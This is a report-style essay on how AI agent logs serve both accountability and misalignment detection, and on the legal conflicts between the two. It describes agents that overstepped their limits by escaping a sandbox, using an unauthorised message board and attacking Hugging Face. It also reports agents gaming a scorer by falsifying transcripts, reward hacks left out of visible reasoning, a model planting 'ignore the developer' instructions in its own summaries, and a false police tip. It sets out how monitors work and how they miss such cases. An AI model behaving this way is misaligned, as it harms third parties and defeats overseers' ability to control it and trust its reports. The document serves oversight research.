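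| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after a shared software service failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and revoked credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
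| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs and investigating |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in its investigation | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, and announced this on 21 July |

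OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came 11 days later. But the first useful alert had come two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. By 27 June the responders knew which evaluation had caused the suspicious activity, which is the kind of information an accountability log records, but they lacked a good estimate of what the agents were trying to do and how far they would go.

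The decision to let the run continue looks worse now than it probably did then. Agents taking a hacking test might well scan a network, so the scan alone was weak evidence of anything more serious. The agents' reasoning would have been far more alarming, but no monitor was reading it, although OpenAI had recorded it. When one agent found a channel that its testers had not meant to exist, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

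*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agreed, blaming both inadequate controls and unexpectedly fast progress in the models. Stronger isolation would have made the July attack less likely, but it would not have shown OpenAI that its models had become more inclined to attack.

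### Which records identified the agents

The records that led to detection were mostly ordinary security logs of network activity, service failures and credentials. The same was true that month at the UK's AI Security Institute, where staff noticed unusual data transfers. These logs showed that something was wrong, but investigators needed other records to establish who had attacked Hugging Face and why.

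Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events, according to The Record, and tried to analyse them with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. When Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, it still did not know who was responsible.

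By comparing their records, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations and identified the attacker more easily than either could have from its own log. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked Hugging Face for help revoking them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

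| Record | What it was used for | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alerts on network and credential use | Detecting suspicious activity, and tracing it to an evaluation | What the agents were trying to achieve |
| Hugging Face's event log | Reconstructing the attack on its systems | Who was behind it |
| Credentials known to both companies | Attributing the attack to OpenAI's agents | Which agents did what, and why |
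| Messages between agents | Connecting individual agents with shared plans | What the agents did not tell each other |
| Transcripts with reasoning | Finding out why agents joined | How they would have acted in other conditions |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found from transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosted test material, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The choice of target suggested that they wanted to steal the answers, but they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. They believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had solved the problems in the intended way. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

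OpenAI's summary puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Both accounts could be true of different agents or different stages of the attack. A list of the files that the agents took from Hugging Face would not settle the question.

The agents' reasoning also helps explain why they tried to falsify their transcripts. METR found that they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be hiding from people, although their actions alone would look like attempts to deceive the people in charge. That distinction matters to safety researchers, but a falsified record is a problem for everyone who has to rely on it.

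Comparing many runs revealed another cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, and these 22% accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. No single transcript would have shown how strongly the misbehaviour was concentrated among these problems, which may have been impossible. When OpenAI later applied its monitors to old training records, it also found that unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. The evidence had been accumulating before the attack, but OpenAI only examined it systematically afterwards.

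### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning and a copy of the message board, from which they recovered more than 70,000 messages and files. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

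This was unusually generous access for outsiders, but it had limits that affected what they could find out:

- **Scope:** OpenAI set the period and the investigators agreed to seven questions. These did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.
- **Systems:** The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.
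- **The main model:** OpenAI had locked the research model away after the incident, so they could not question it or rerun it with one condition changed.
- **Times:** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions.

The missing times are surprising because the time of each action is one of the most basic fields in an accountability log. METR had to reconstruct the times and tested its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

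OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This set couldn't show what share of agents joined the attack, because it left out many that stayed away. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of which were already in the first set. As a result, METR substantially expanded and revised its report.

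To estimate what was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant agent activity on the board. This check is useful in any investigation because it compares two records that should agree. It misses conversations that left no message on the board, and METR found that agents had sometimes communicated elsewhere.

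Some of the surviving records were also unreliable. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. All the examples it found were small experiments that were easy to spot, but its automated search missed some, so the true share is probably higher. OpenAI copied the message board only on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter it. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter it, but cannot rule it out.

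Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did most of the reading and made mistakes. One analysis agent described a malicious code submission without making clear that it was malicious. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR saw no specific evidence that the agents were deliberately protecting the model, but using a model to investigate itself is awkward when it might one day have a reason to protect itself.

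METR accepted the computing credit but no payment, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it considered how the report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators. An outside investigation on these terms is much better evidence than a company's account alone, but the company still controls what the investigators can see.

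### The layered system of October 2026

OpenAI responded to the incident by extending its monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out the new system in layers:

| Layer | Component |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | An AI model that reviews the agent's work |
| 2 | An AI agent that investigates further |
| 3 | An automated investigation |
| Last | Human responders |

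The usual reason for such a design is that a probe takes little enough compute to run on nearly everything, while an investigating agent takes so much that it is worth running only on suspicious cases. The system also checks what agents did against network records, which is a sensible addition after July because those records don't depend on the agent's own transcript. If an agent falsifies a tool call, its transcript and the network record shouldn't match.

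OpenAI tested the system on recorded incidents. The system flagged 91.4% of them for misalignment review, so the other 8.6% would have escaped review. It rated 79.6% urgent, and the difference of about 12 percentage points between the two rates matters if people respond more slowly to cases without an urgent rating.

These figures are better than a comparison with employees' reports, because the test cases include real misbehaviour and OpenAI published the misses. They probably still overstate how well the monitors would catch new kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI could only record incidents it had discovered, and it had used what it learned from the July investigation to make its monitors better at catching similar behaviour.

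The same caution applies to a replay of the Hugging Face incident. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they were supposed to work, compared with 11 days in the original incident. But the developers already knew what had happened. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June people saw an alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the run continue.

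### Looking at what nobody flagged

OpenAI's new system also randomly samples 5% of the activity that no monitor has flagged. This addresses the main weakness of the March figures, because the sample can reveal cases that the first layers miss.

How well it works depends on how many bad episodes there are. If OpenAI samples whole episodes independently, the chance of including at least one of k missed episodes is:

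1 − 0.95ᵏ

A 5% sample has a 5% chance of including a single missed episode, a 40% chance of including at least one of ten, and a 92% chance of including at least one of fifty. In July, it would have covered about 60 of the 1,200 agents that used the message board. It would therefore be very likely to catch a widespread habit but unlikely to catch a single act of sabotage.

Sampling unflagged activity also makes it possible to estimate how many bad episodes the monitors miss. If reviewers find 5 bad episodes in a 5% sample, there were probably around 100 in all the unflagged activity. This estimate is a lower bound, because reviewers may count a bad episode as clean if the agent's reasoning and actions both look innocent. The rate of scheming that no available reviewer can recognise remains unknown.

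Delays in finding incidents add to the uncertainty, because a recent period may look clean until someone finds its incidents. OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour on 16 September 2026. In one, an unreleased model had inserted instructions into 27 of its own context summaries, including instructions to ignore the developer's messages. A log that kept the conversation but left out the summaries would not have shown these instructions. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If both are right, that case went unnoticed for more than four months.

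OpenAI has now set itself a deadline of six business days to disclose a case that is ready for publication, and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations will take longer. These deadlines can shorten the wait between discovery and disclosure, but they don't affect how long an incident goes unnoticed.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its authority and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had applied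 it.

This is a good argument for monitoring more activity, since many of the failures so far were visible to anyone who looked. It is much weaker evidence that monitoring catches nearly everything. An agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue, and METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

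## Legal and incentive conflicts between the two purposes

Anyone suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face would want the same transcripts that METR read to find out why it happened. A company that keeps full instructions, reasoning and links between episodes is more likely to catch a misaligned agent, but it also has more personal data to protect and more evidence that a court can order it to hand over.

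### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. Most agent transcripts contain some, such as the names in an email or the addresses in a shipping order. Article 5 sets three limits that matter here:

- purpose limitation, which means that a company must collect data for stated purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways
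- data minimisation, which means that it may hold only the data those purposes need
- storage limitation, which means that it may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as those purposes need them.

Accountability logs fit these rules fairly well because an auditor can usually list the necessary fields in advance. Researchers trying to detect misalignment often learn which details mattered only after they have found the problem, so their logs fit the rules badly.

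What counts as necessary depends on the purpose, so a company benefits from naming detection as a purpose from the start. If it logged only to prove who approved an edit, it would struggle to justify keeping the customer's whole message, or giving that message to a monitor a year later. The company would usually rely on its legitimate interests as the legal basis, so it must also weigh them against the interests of the people in the logs. Comparing two model versions without knowing who the users were should pass that test more easily than linking one person's sessions over two years, although an attack spread over many sessions may be visible only through such links.

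The GDPR's exceptions also favour accountability. A company may refuse a customer's request to erase their data if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. No exception mentions detecting misbehaving software. There is one for scientific research, which also has looser limits on reuse and storage if the researchers use safeguards. A developer investigating why its models game their tests could plausibly rely on this exception, but a cautious lawyer would probably not treat routine monitoring of a commercial product as research.

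The AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. In *EU AI Act Article 12* (2026), Hepp, whose company sells tamper-proof timestamps, advises companies to document why they keep each log and to replace personal details with pseudonyms or hashes. An auditor can still check that two entries in such a log concern the same user, but the log is less useful to a safety researcher, because redaction changes what an agent reads in a replay. Pseudonymised data also remain personal data under the GDPR, so the company loses detail and must still comply with the regulation.

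Reading stored data can lead to a lawsuit even when the data was stored lawfully. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users have proposed a class action accusing OpenAI of letting outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The allegation is unproven, but any monitoring system that sends its alerts to human reviewers carries a similar risk.

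### The court orders over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers joined. The case shows how far an American court will go to obtain AI logs, although it concerns copyright and chat conversations rather than a misbehaving agent.

In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Until then OpenAI had normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The dispute then turned to how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. The dates below come mainly from Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

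| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The Times demands 1.4 billion conversations |
| July 2025 | The publishers ask the court for a sample of 120 million; OpenAI offers 20 million with personal details removed, and they accept this for the time being |
| 26 September 2025 | OpenAI's duty to keep all new logs ends |
| October 2025 | OpenAI offers only the conversations in the sample that match search terms |
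| 7 November 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to produce all 20 million |
| 5 January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds the order, and OpenAI complies |

The judges accepted that users had a real interest in privacy. They thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order restricting use of the data were enough to protect it. They also rejected OpenAI's argument that the court had to choose the least burdensome method.

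For detection, the most important part of the ruling is that even unrelated conversations can be relevant. Most of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' articles, but the judges held that they could still matter because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence. If someone sued over an agent's harmful act and the developer called it a freak event, the same reasoning would make thousands of ordinary episodes relevant, because they would help show whether the act was unusual. A court might not extend the ruling that far. If it did, the comparable records that a safety team collects to find an agent's habits would be among the first things a claimant asked for.

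Detection tools can also weaken a company's objections to disclosure. In July 2026 the publishers asked a judge to sanction OpenAI. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misrepresenting for two years its ability to search its training data and logs. They also accuse it of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), describes their claim that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations when it called such work too burdensome. These are one side's allegations, but a good monitoring team builds a similar large, searchable sample with names removed. A company that has one will find it hard to tell a judge that searching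 its logs is impractical.

The preservation order didn't affect businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or answers. This is the clearest evidence in the case that recording less can protect a company from disclosure. But without these records, the provider can't search old episodes when it discovers a new kind of misbehaviour.

Deciding not to record is very different from deleting records once a lawsuit is likely. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025) left both sides' duties under Rule 37(e) in place. That federal rule lets a judge act against a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a case. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable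 to that party. The same stipulation let OpenAI stop keeping data it had already preserved from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It gives no reason, though stricter data protection law there is a plausible one.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure than American ones. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) narrows this gap for defective products, including software. It covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. National parliaments must write it into national law, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that several countries still had only draft bills in June 2026. Jones Day also notes that a substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules, which matters for agents because developers update them often.

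Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage: death or injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Hugging Face couldn't claim, because it is a company. A customer of Ana's who was overcharged for shipping couldn't either, because an overcharge alone isn't one of these kinds of damage. Someone whose family photos were deleted by an agent could claim for the lost data.

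That person would have to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive helps in several steps:

1. The claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can restrict who sees trade secrets, and can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
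3. If the company fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the company does disclose, but the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.
5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The words "at the defendant's disposal" give a company a reason to record less, because it can't disclose a reasoning trace it never had. The fourth and fifth steps give it a reason to record more, because a company facing a presumption has to show that its agent worked properly, and that is difficult with a log that has little detail.

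A missing log can count against the company directly. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. This presumption strengthens the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems once that duty begins, but only for what the duty covers, and it doesn't clearly cover reasoning or probe scores.

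A developer also gains little legal protection by not looking for reward hacking that others have learned to find. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is objective, so it doesn't depend on what the manufacturer itself knew.

The directive's time limits for suing can run longer than a company keeps its logs. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who was responsible, and in most cases must sue within ten years of the product going on the market. A company that deletes its logs after six months may have none left to defend itself with. But the directive doesn't change the GDPR, so it doesn't by itself allow a company to keep every transcript for ten years as a precaution.

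### When recording less pays

A simple model shows how these rules affect a company's choice. Its expected yearly payout is:

payout = p × (1 − f) × w × L

Here p is the chance of a harmful incident, f is the share of incidents that detection telemetry prevents, w is the chance that the claimant wins, and L is the loss. As an invented example, suppose p is 2%, L is €10 million, and w is 30% if the company keeps a thin log and 60% if it keeps a rich one.

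The company expects to pay €60,000 a year with the thin log and €72,000 with a rich log that prevents 40% of incidents. The rich log reduces the expected harm to other people by €80,000 a year, but it costs the company €12,000 more, before running costs. The rich log would have to prevent half of all incidents for the company to break even.

Now suppose courts presume a defect more readily when records are thin, so the claimant wins 50% of those cases. The thin log then costs €100,000 a year, and the rich log is cheaper if it prevents at least 17% of incidents. Such a presumption can therefore bring the company's interests closer to everyone else's without restricting what courts may see.

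The model assumes that a rich log helps the claimant. If the agent usually behaves well, the log may instead hurt the claimant by showing that the user gave a bad instruction. The model also leaves out reputation, regulators' fines and the commercial value of an agent that works, all of which can give companies reasons to record more. It is unclear how companies weigh these factors. OpenAI has published embarrassing incidents that no law obviously forced it to disclose, so fear of liability can't be the only factor.

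### Who holds the reasoning

A company may be unable to record everything even if it wants to. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) criticised OpenAI's o3 for tending to show users only a sanitised summary of its reasoning, and argued that this affected outside auditors too.

Business customers faced much the same limits. According to their 2025 documentation, the APIs (the interfaces through which software calls a model) of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered summaries of their newest models' reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic could also return the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that the model could continue from it in a later step. Customers could store this text but not read it. Developers change these terms from one model to the next, so deployers have to check them for every version they use.

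Developers have both commercial and safety reasons to hide a model's raw reasoning from customers. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it said that one reason for hiding the reasoning was that competitors could train on it. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning without first training the model to make it acceptable, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered text. Hiding the reasoning may therefore help the developer detect misalignment while making it harder for the customer to account for what happened.

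A deployer that can't see a model's reasoning probably doesn't break the AI Act, which requires it to keep only the logs under its control. It can run into difficulty if it has promised more, for instance by adopting the Singapore guidance that recommends logging reasoning traces. It may then record a summary of the reasoning in a field called "reasoning". Another model may have written that summary, and an investigator who mistakes it for the original reasoning could easily read too much into what it leaves out.

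| Record | Usual holder | What the others can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| User's identity, permissions and approvals | Deployer | The developer can't tell whether the user authorised an act |
| Tool calls and their outputs | Deployer, and sometimes the developer for a limited time | An outside company sees only what reached its own systems |
| Raw reasoning | Developer | The deployer can't check whether the summary is fair |
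| Internal activations | Developer, if it records or can recompute them | The deployer can't run a probe |
| Episodes of the same model at other companies | Developer | The deployer can't tell a habit from an accident |

Because of this division, a claimant who sues only the deployer may get the tool calls and approvals but not the model's reasoning. Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can also be liable, so the claimant may be able to sue the model's developer too and ask for the rest. With an open-weight model, the deployer often runs everything itself and holds all of these records except those of episodes at other companies.

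### Reasoning is a poor witness and a good lead

If a court obtains an agent's reasoning, treating it as a confession or an alibi would be risky, because nobody can put the agent under oath, and questioning a copy later produces new text instead of testing the original reasoning. American hearsay rules apply to statements by people, so a court might admit a reasoning trace more easily than a witness's diary, with less opportunity for anyone to challenge it.

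Mythos 5's reasoning in the AISI incident contained support for both conclusions about whether its target was real, so each side in a lawsuit could quote the passage that helped its case.

A trace that contains no sign of wrongdoing is harder still to interpret. After Google's accidental penalty, for example, 36.4% of reward hacks went unmentioned in the reasoning, up from 11.2%. Suppose that 20% of an agent's runs on some task are hacks, and that honest runs never mention hacking. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a run with a silent trace is a hack:

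- before the penalty took effect: 0.25 × 0.112 = 0.028, or about 2.7%
- afterwards: 0.25 × 0.364 = 0.091, or about 8.3%.

The same innocent-looking text is about three times as likely to hide a hack in the second case. A judge couldn't tell from the text which case applied. The training records would show it, but the developer holds them and may well be the defendant.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) makes a related criticism of the Hugging Face investigation, which relied mainly on what the agents had written about themselves. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research in which monitoring could fail when an AI's reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong.

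Reasoning can still be useful for screening. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring it will miss some misbehaviour and recommend it alongside other methods. Henry quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For screening, the reasoning doesn't have to be a complete or sincere account, as long as it prompts someone to investigate.

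### Aviation keeps blame apart from prevention

Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict for decades. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Countries are to keep the investigation separate from judicial proceedings. Cockpit voice recordings and witness statements should stay with the investigators unless a designated authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely damage to the current and future investigations.

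American law bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages, but it allows the investigators' factual reports. To obtain a cockpit recording that isn't public, a party has to persuade a judge, who first reviews the material in private, that it needs the recording for a fair trial. Bereaved families can still sue and use the facts, but the law restricts their use of the board's opinion about the cause and of the most sensitive recording.

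An aircraft carries two recorders, and the law treats them differently. The flight data recorder stores measurements and control positions, much like a log of an AI agent's tool calls. The voice recorder captures what the crew said as they worked out what to do, which is closer to a reasoning trace.

The reasons for protecting cockpit recordings apply less well to agent logs. Pilots have privacy and careers to protect, and they might say less in the cockpit if their words could be used in court. A model has no career, but its developer faces liability and controls the training that shapes what the model writes. Protecting agent logs in the same way could therefore shield the developer, the party with the most to hide. Aviation has independent investigators with legal powers, whereas METR examined OpenAI's records by invitation and on agreed terms. Investigators also know when a plane has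 crashed, while a sandbagging agent may leave no visible damage.

Programmes that analyse data from routine flights are a better model for detecting misalignment. Many airlines use them to find habits such as unstable landings before anyone gets hurt, which is similar to comparing many episodes of one AI model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promises not to use data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts, and the airline has to correct the problems it finds. The exception for deliberate acts is awkward for AI because investigators are often trying to find out whether an act was deliberate. The promise also binds only the FAA, not private claimants.

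Aviation also shows how short retention can destroy evidence. When a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the voice recorder held only two hours of audio and kept running after landing, so it overwrote the recording of the blowout. Later that year, Congress voted to require 25-hour recorders.

### Protected analysis in hospitals

American hospitals face a conflict between learning from errors and defending lawsuits about them. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, which studies them alongside those from many other hospitals. Courts generally can't order the disclosure of this material or admit it as evidence, with narrow exceptions that include some criminal cases.

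The act does not protect the patient's medical record or any other original record. If a nurse gives the wrong dose, the patient's lawyer can still get the chart, but the hospital's later analysis of why nurses keep confusing two drugs can stay confidential. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that hospitals couldn't use the act to withhold incident reports that state law required them to keep.

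For an agent, the tool calls and approvals clearly resemble the chart. Counterfactual reruns, comparisons across episodes and reviewers' notes resemble the later analysis, since someone produces them afterwards to learn from the event. It would be reasonable to draw a line between the two, because protecting the analysis would remove one reason not to investigate, and the claimant would still have the record of what happened.

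Reasoning traces are hard to classify because, like the chart, they are produced during the event, but they are mainly used to explain it. If they counted as protected analysis, a company could withhold evidence that no later work can replace. A monitor's score is also hard to classify if it arrived in time to prevent the harm, because the claimant would want to show that the company ignored a warning.

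The hospital comparison also fails because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. Thousands of hospitals can pool their reports without revealing much about any one of them, but a shared report about a new kind of AI misbehaviour would often identify the company it came from. A legal privilege also does not guarantee that anyone acts on what they learn, so confidential findings without a duty to fix the problem could leave the public worse off.

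### Two recorders in an automated car

Regulators of automated cars have chosen separate recorders. UN rules require a car with an automated lane-keeping system to carry a data storage system for automated driving, mainly to establish whether the person or the automated system was driving. This recorder logs when the lane-keeping system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when certain emergency manoeuvres took place. A separate event data recorder captures speed, braking and similar data from the few seconds around a crash.

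Germany's road traffic law handles retention in a way that other regulators could copy. It requires data about changes of control to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Six months is a maximum, whereas the AI Act sets a minimum, and the longer period begins with an event that is easy to recognise.

This supports giving each record its own fields and time limit. But control rarely passes between a user and an agent as clearly as it does between a driver and an automated car. A user may give a vague instruction, approve one step and never see the next forty. Neither recorder's data shows why an automated car misjudged a situation, or would show that one version of the software regularly drives too close to cyclists without hitting any. To find that, the manufacturer has to analyse sensor data and the software's decisions over many journeys. This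 requires a third body of data, which the manufacturer controls.

A company that controls the data can withhold it. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi then dragged her about six metres. Its recordings captured the dragging, but Cruise left it out of its report to the federal safety regulator, and in 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report. Separate recorders would not have helped the regulator if it had relied only on the company's summary.

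### Can anyone be held to account without detection?

In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI whose workings nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that capabilities must not advance at the expense of our ability to scrutinise them. They reject the framing in the precedents, which treat accountability and learning as conflicting aims that the law has to keep apart.

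In one incident, an Anthropic agent submitted a false tip to a real police department. For a person, this would normally be a crime only if they knew the tip was false. An accountability log would contain the tip's text and the time of submission, but detection telemetry would be needed to investigate whether the agent thought the police department was part of an exercise. Because an AI agent can't stand trial, a court would instead ask whether earlier runs showed that the model tended to do this, and whether the company should have noticed. Answering that takes comparable records of other episodes, and perhaps reruns.

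O'Keefe and Winter also work on what they call law-following AI. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes it as both agents designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, and a proposal to require this design in some settings. A regulator couldn't enforce that requirement using only a list of an agent's lawful acts, because an agent that obeys the law only when it expects someone to check would produce the same list.

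The argument is strong where liability depends on what someone knew, intended or should have foreseen, and weaker elsewhere. Under the Product Liability Directive, a person whose photos an agent deleted can win without showing why the agent deleted them, because the test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. For many ordinary claims, a good record of the agent's actions will probably be enough.

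A practical reply is to build accountability that doesn't depend on understanding the model. 張 (2026), in *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀 AI推理追蹤的審計危機與可控性焦慮*, a Chinese-language newspaper column, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for outside controls and audits that keep a system safe even when nobody can fully trust its model. The column also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitting that the company's ability to monitor models through their reasoning is declining. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. If this continues, a legal system that relied on visible reasoning would have less and less evidence to use.

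Outside controls are worth having in any case, but a court can't use them to determine whether a company ignored signs that its model was becoming more dangerous. Monitoring can use evidence other than a model's written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability by how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Activation probes and reruns would count as such evidence. No disclosure order or logging duty can recover reasoning that a model never wrote down, so O'Keefe and Winter's position bears on how developers build models as well as on what they store.

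## Designs for a logging system that serves both purposes

Auditors and safety researchers need records of many of the same events, so a company can either keep a separate log for each group or have both use one log. This choice affects who can read an agent's reasoning, how long the company keeps it, and whether anyone can match it with the action it led to.

### Three designs compared

The simplest design is a single log that Ana's manager, an outside auditor and the safety team can all read. But then anyone allowed to check an approval can also read the customer details in the instructions, and every field has to be kept for the same length of time. A cautious company would probably respond by recording less.

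In one design, the compliance department logs tool calls and approvals, and the safety team keeps transcripts in a separate system. Each system has its own readers and retention period. But the systems may use different clocks and identifiers, in which case nobody can be sure which reasoning came before which edit.

The remaining design has one capture layer, software between the model and its tools. This layer records each event once, gives it an identifier and a timestamp, and sends its parts to separate stores, each with its own access rules and retention period.

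| | One log for everyone | Two separate systems | One capture layer, separate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an action with the reasoning behind it | Easy | Difficult if clocks or identifiers differ | Easy |
| Readers of private text | Everyone with access | Safety team | Safety team, and others for a named event |
| Retention | One period for everything | Separate periods | Separate periods |
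| Effect of a fault in the recording software | Everyone loses the event | The other system may still have it | Everyone loses the event |

The last row describes a weakness of shared capture. A company can reduce it by keeping ordinary network logs as an independent check, as OpenAI now does.Keeping records in separate stores also doesn't shield them from a court, because the company controls all the stores.

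No published test seems to compare the three designs directly, so the case for shared capture depends on studies of its parts.

### Recording a run on three surfaces

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a logging package that sorts what an agent does into three "surfaces":

- The operational surface covers the functions that the agent's software runs, with their arguments, results and duration.
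- The cognitive surface covers what passes to and from the model, including any plan or reasoning that the model exposes.
- The contextual surface covers dealings with outside systems, such as databases, websites and files.

Every event has an envelope with the same fields: an identifier, the name of the surface, the trace and span IDs, and an exact time. In Ana's episode, the operational surface would hold the edit, the cognitive surface would hold the remark that the tests cover only twelve orders, and the contextual surface would show the agent reading the test file. The shared envelope lets a reader put these events in order.

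The surfaces are a good starting point for separate stores, although private data can appear on any of them. For example, a database result on the contextual surface may well contain a customer's address. The package also stores many arguments and results only as summaries, which would not be enough for a replay. It has no dedicated field for approvals or monitor scores, so a shared system would have to add them.

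### Storage outside the agent's reach

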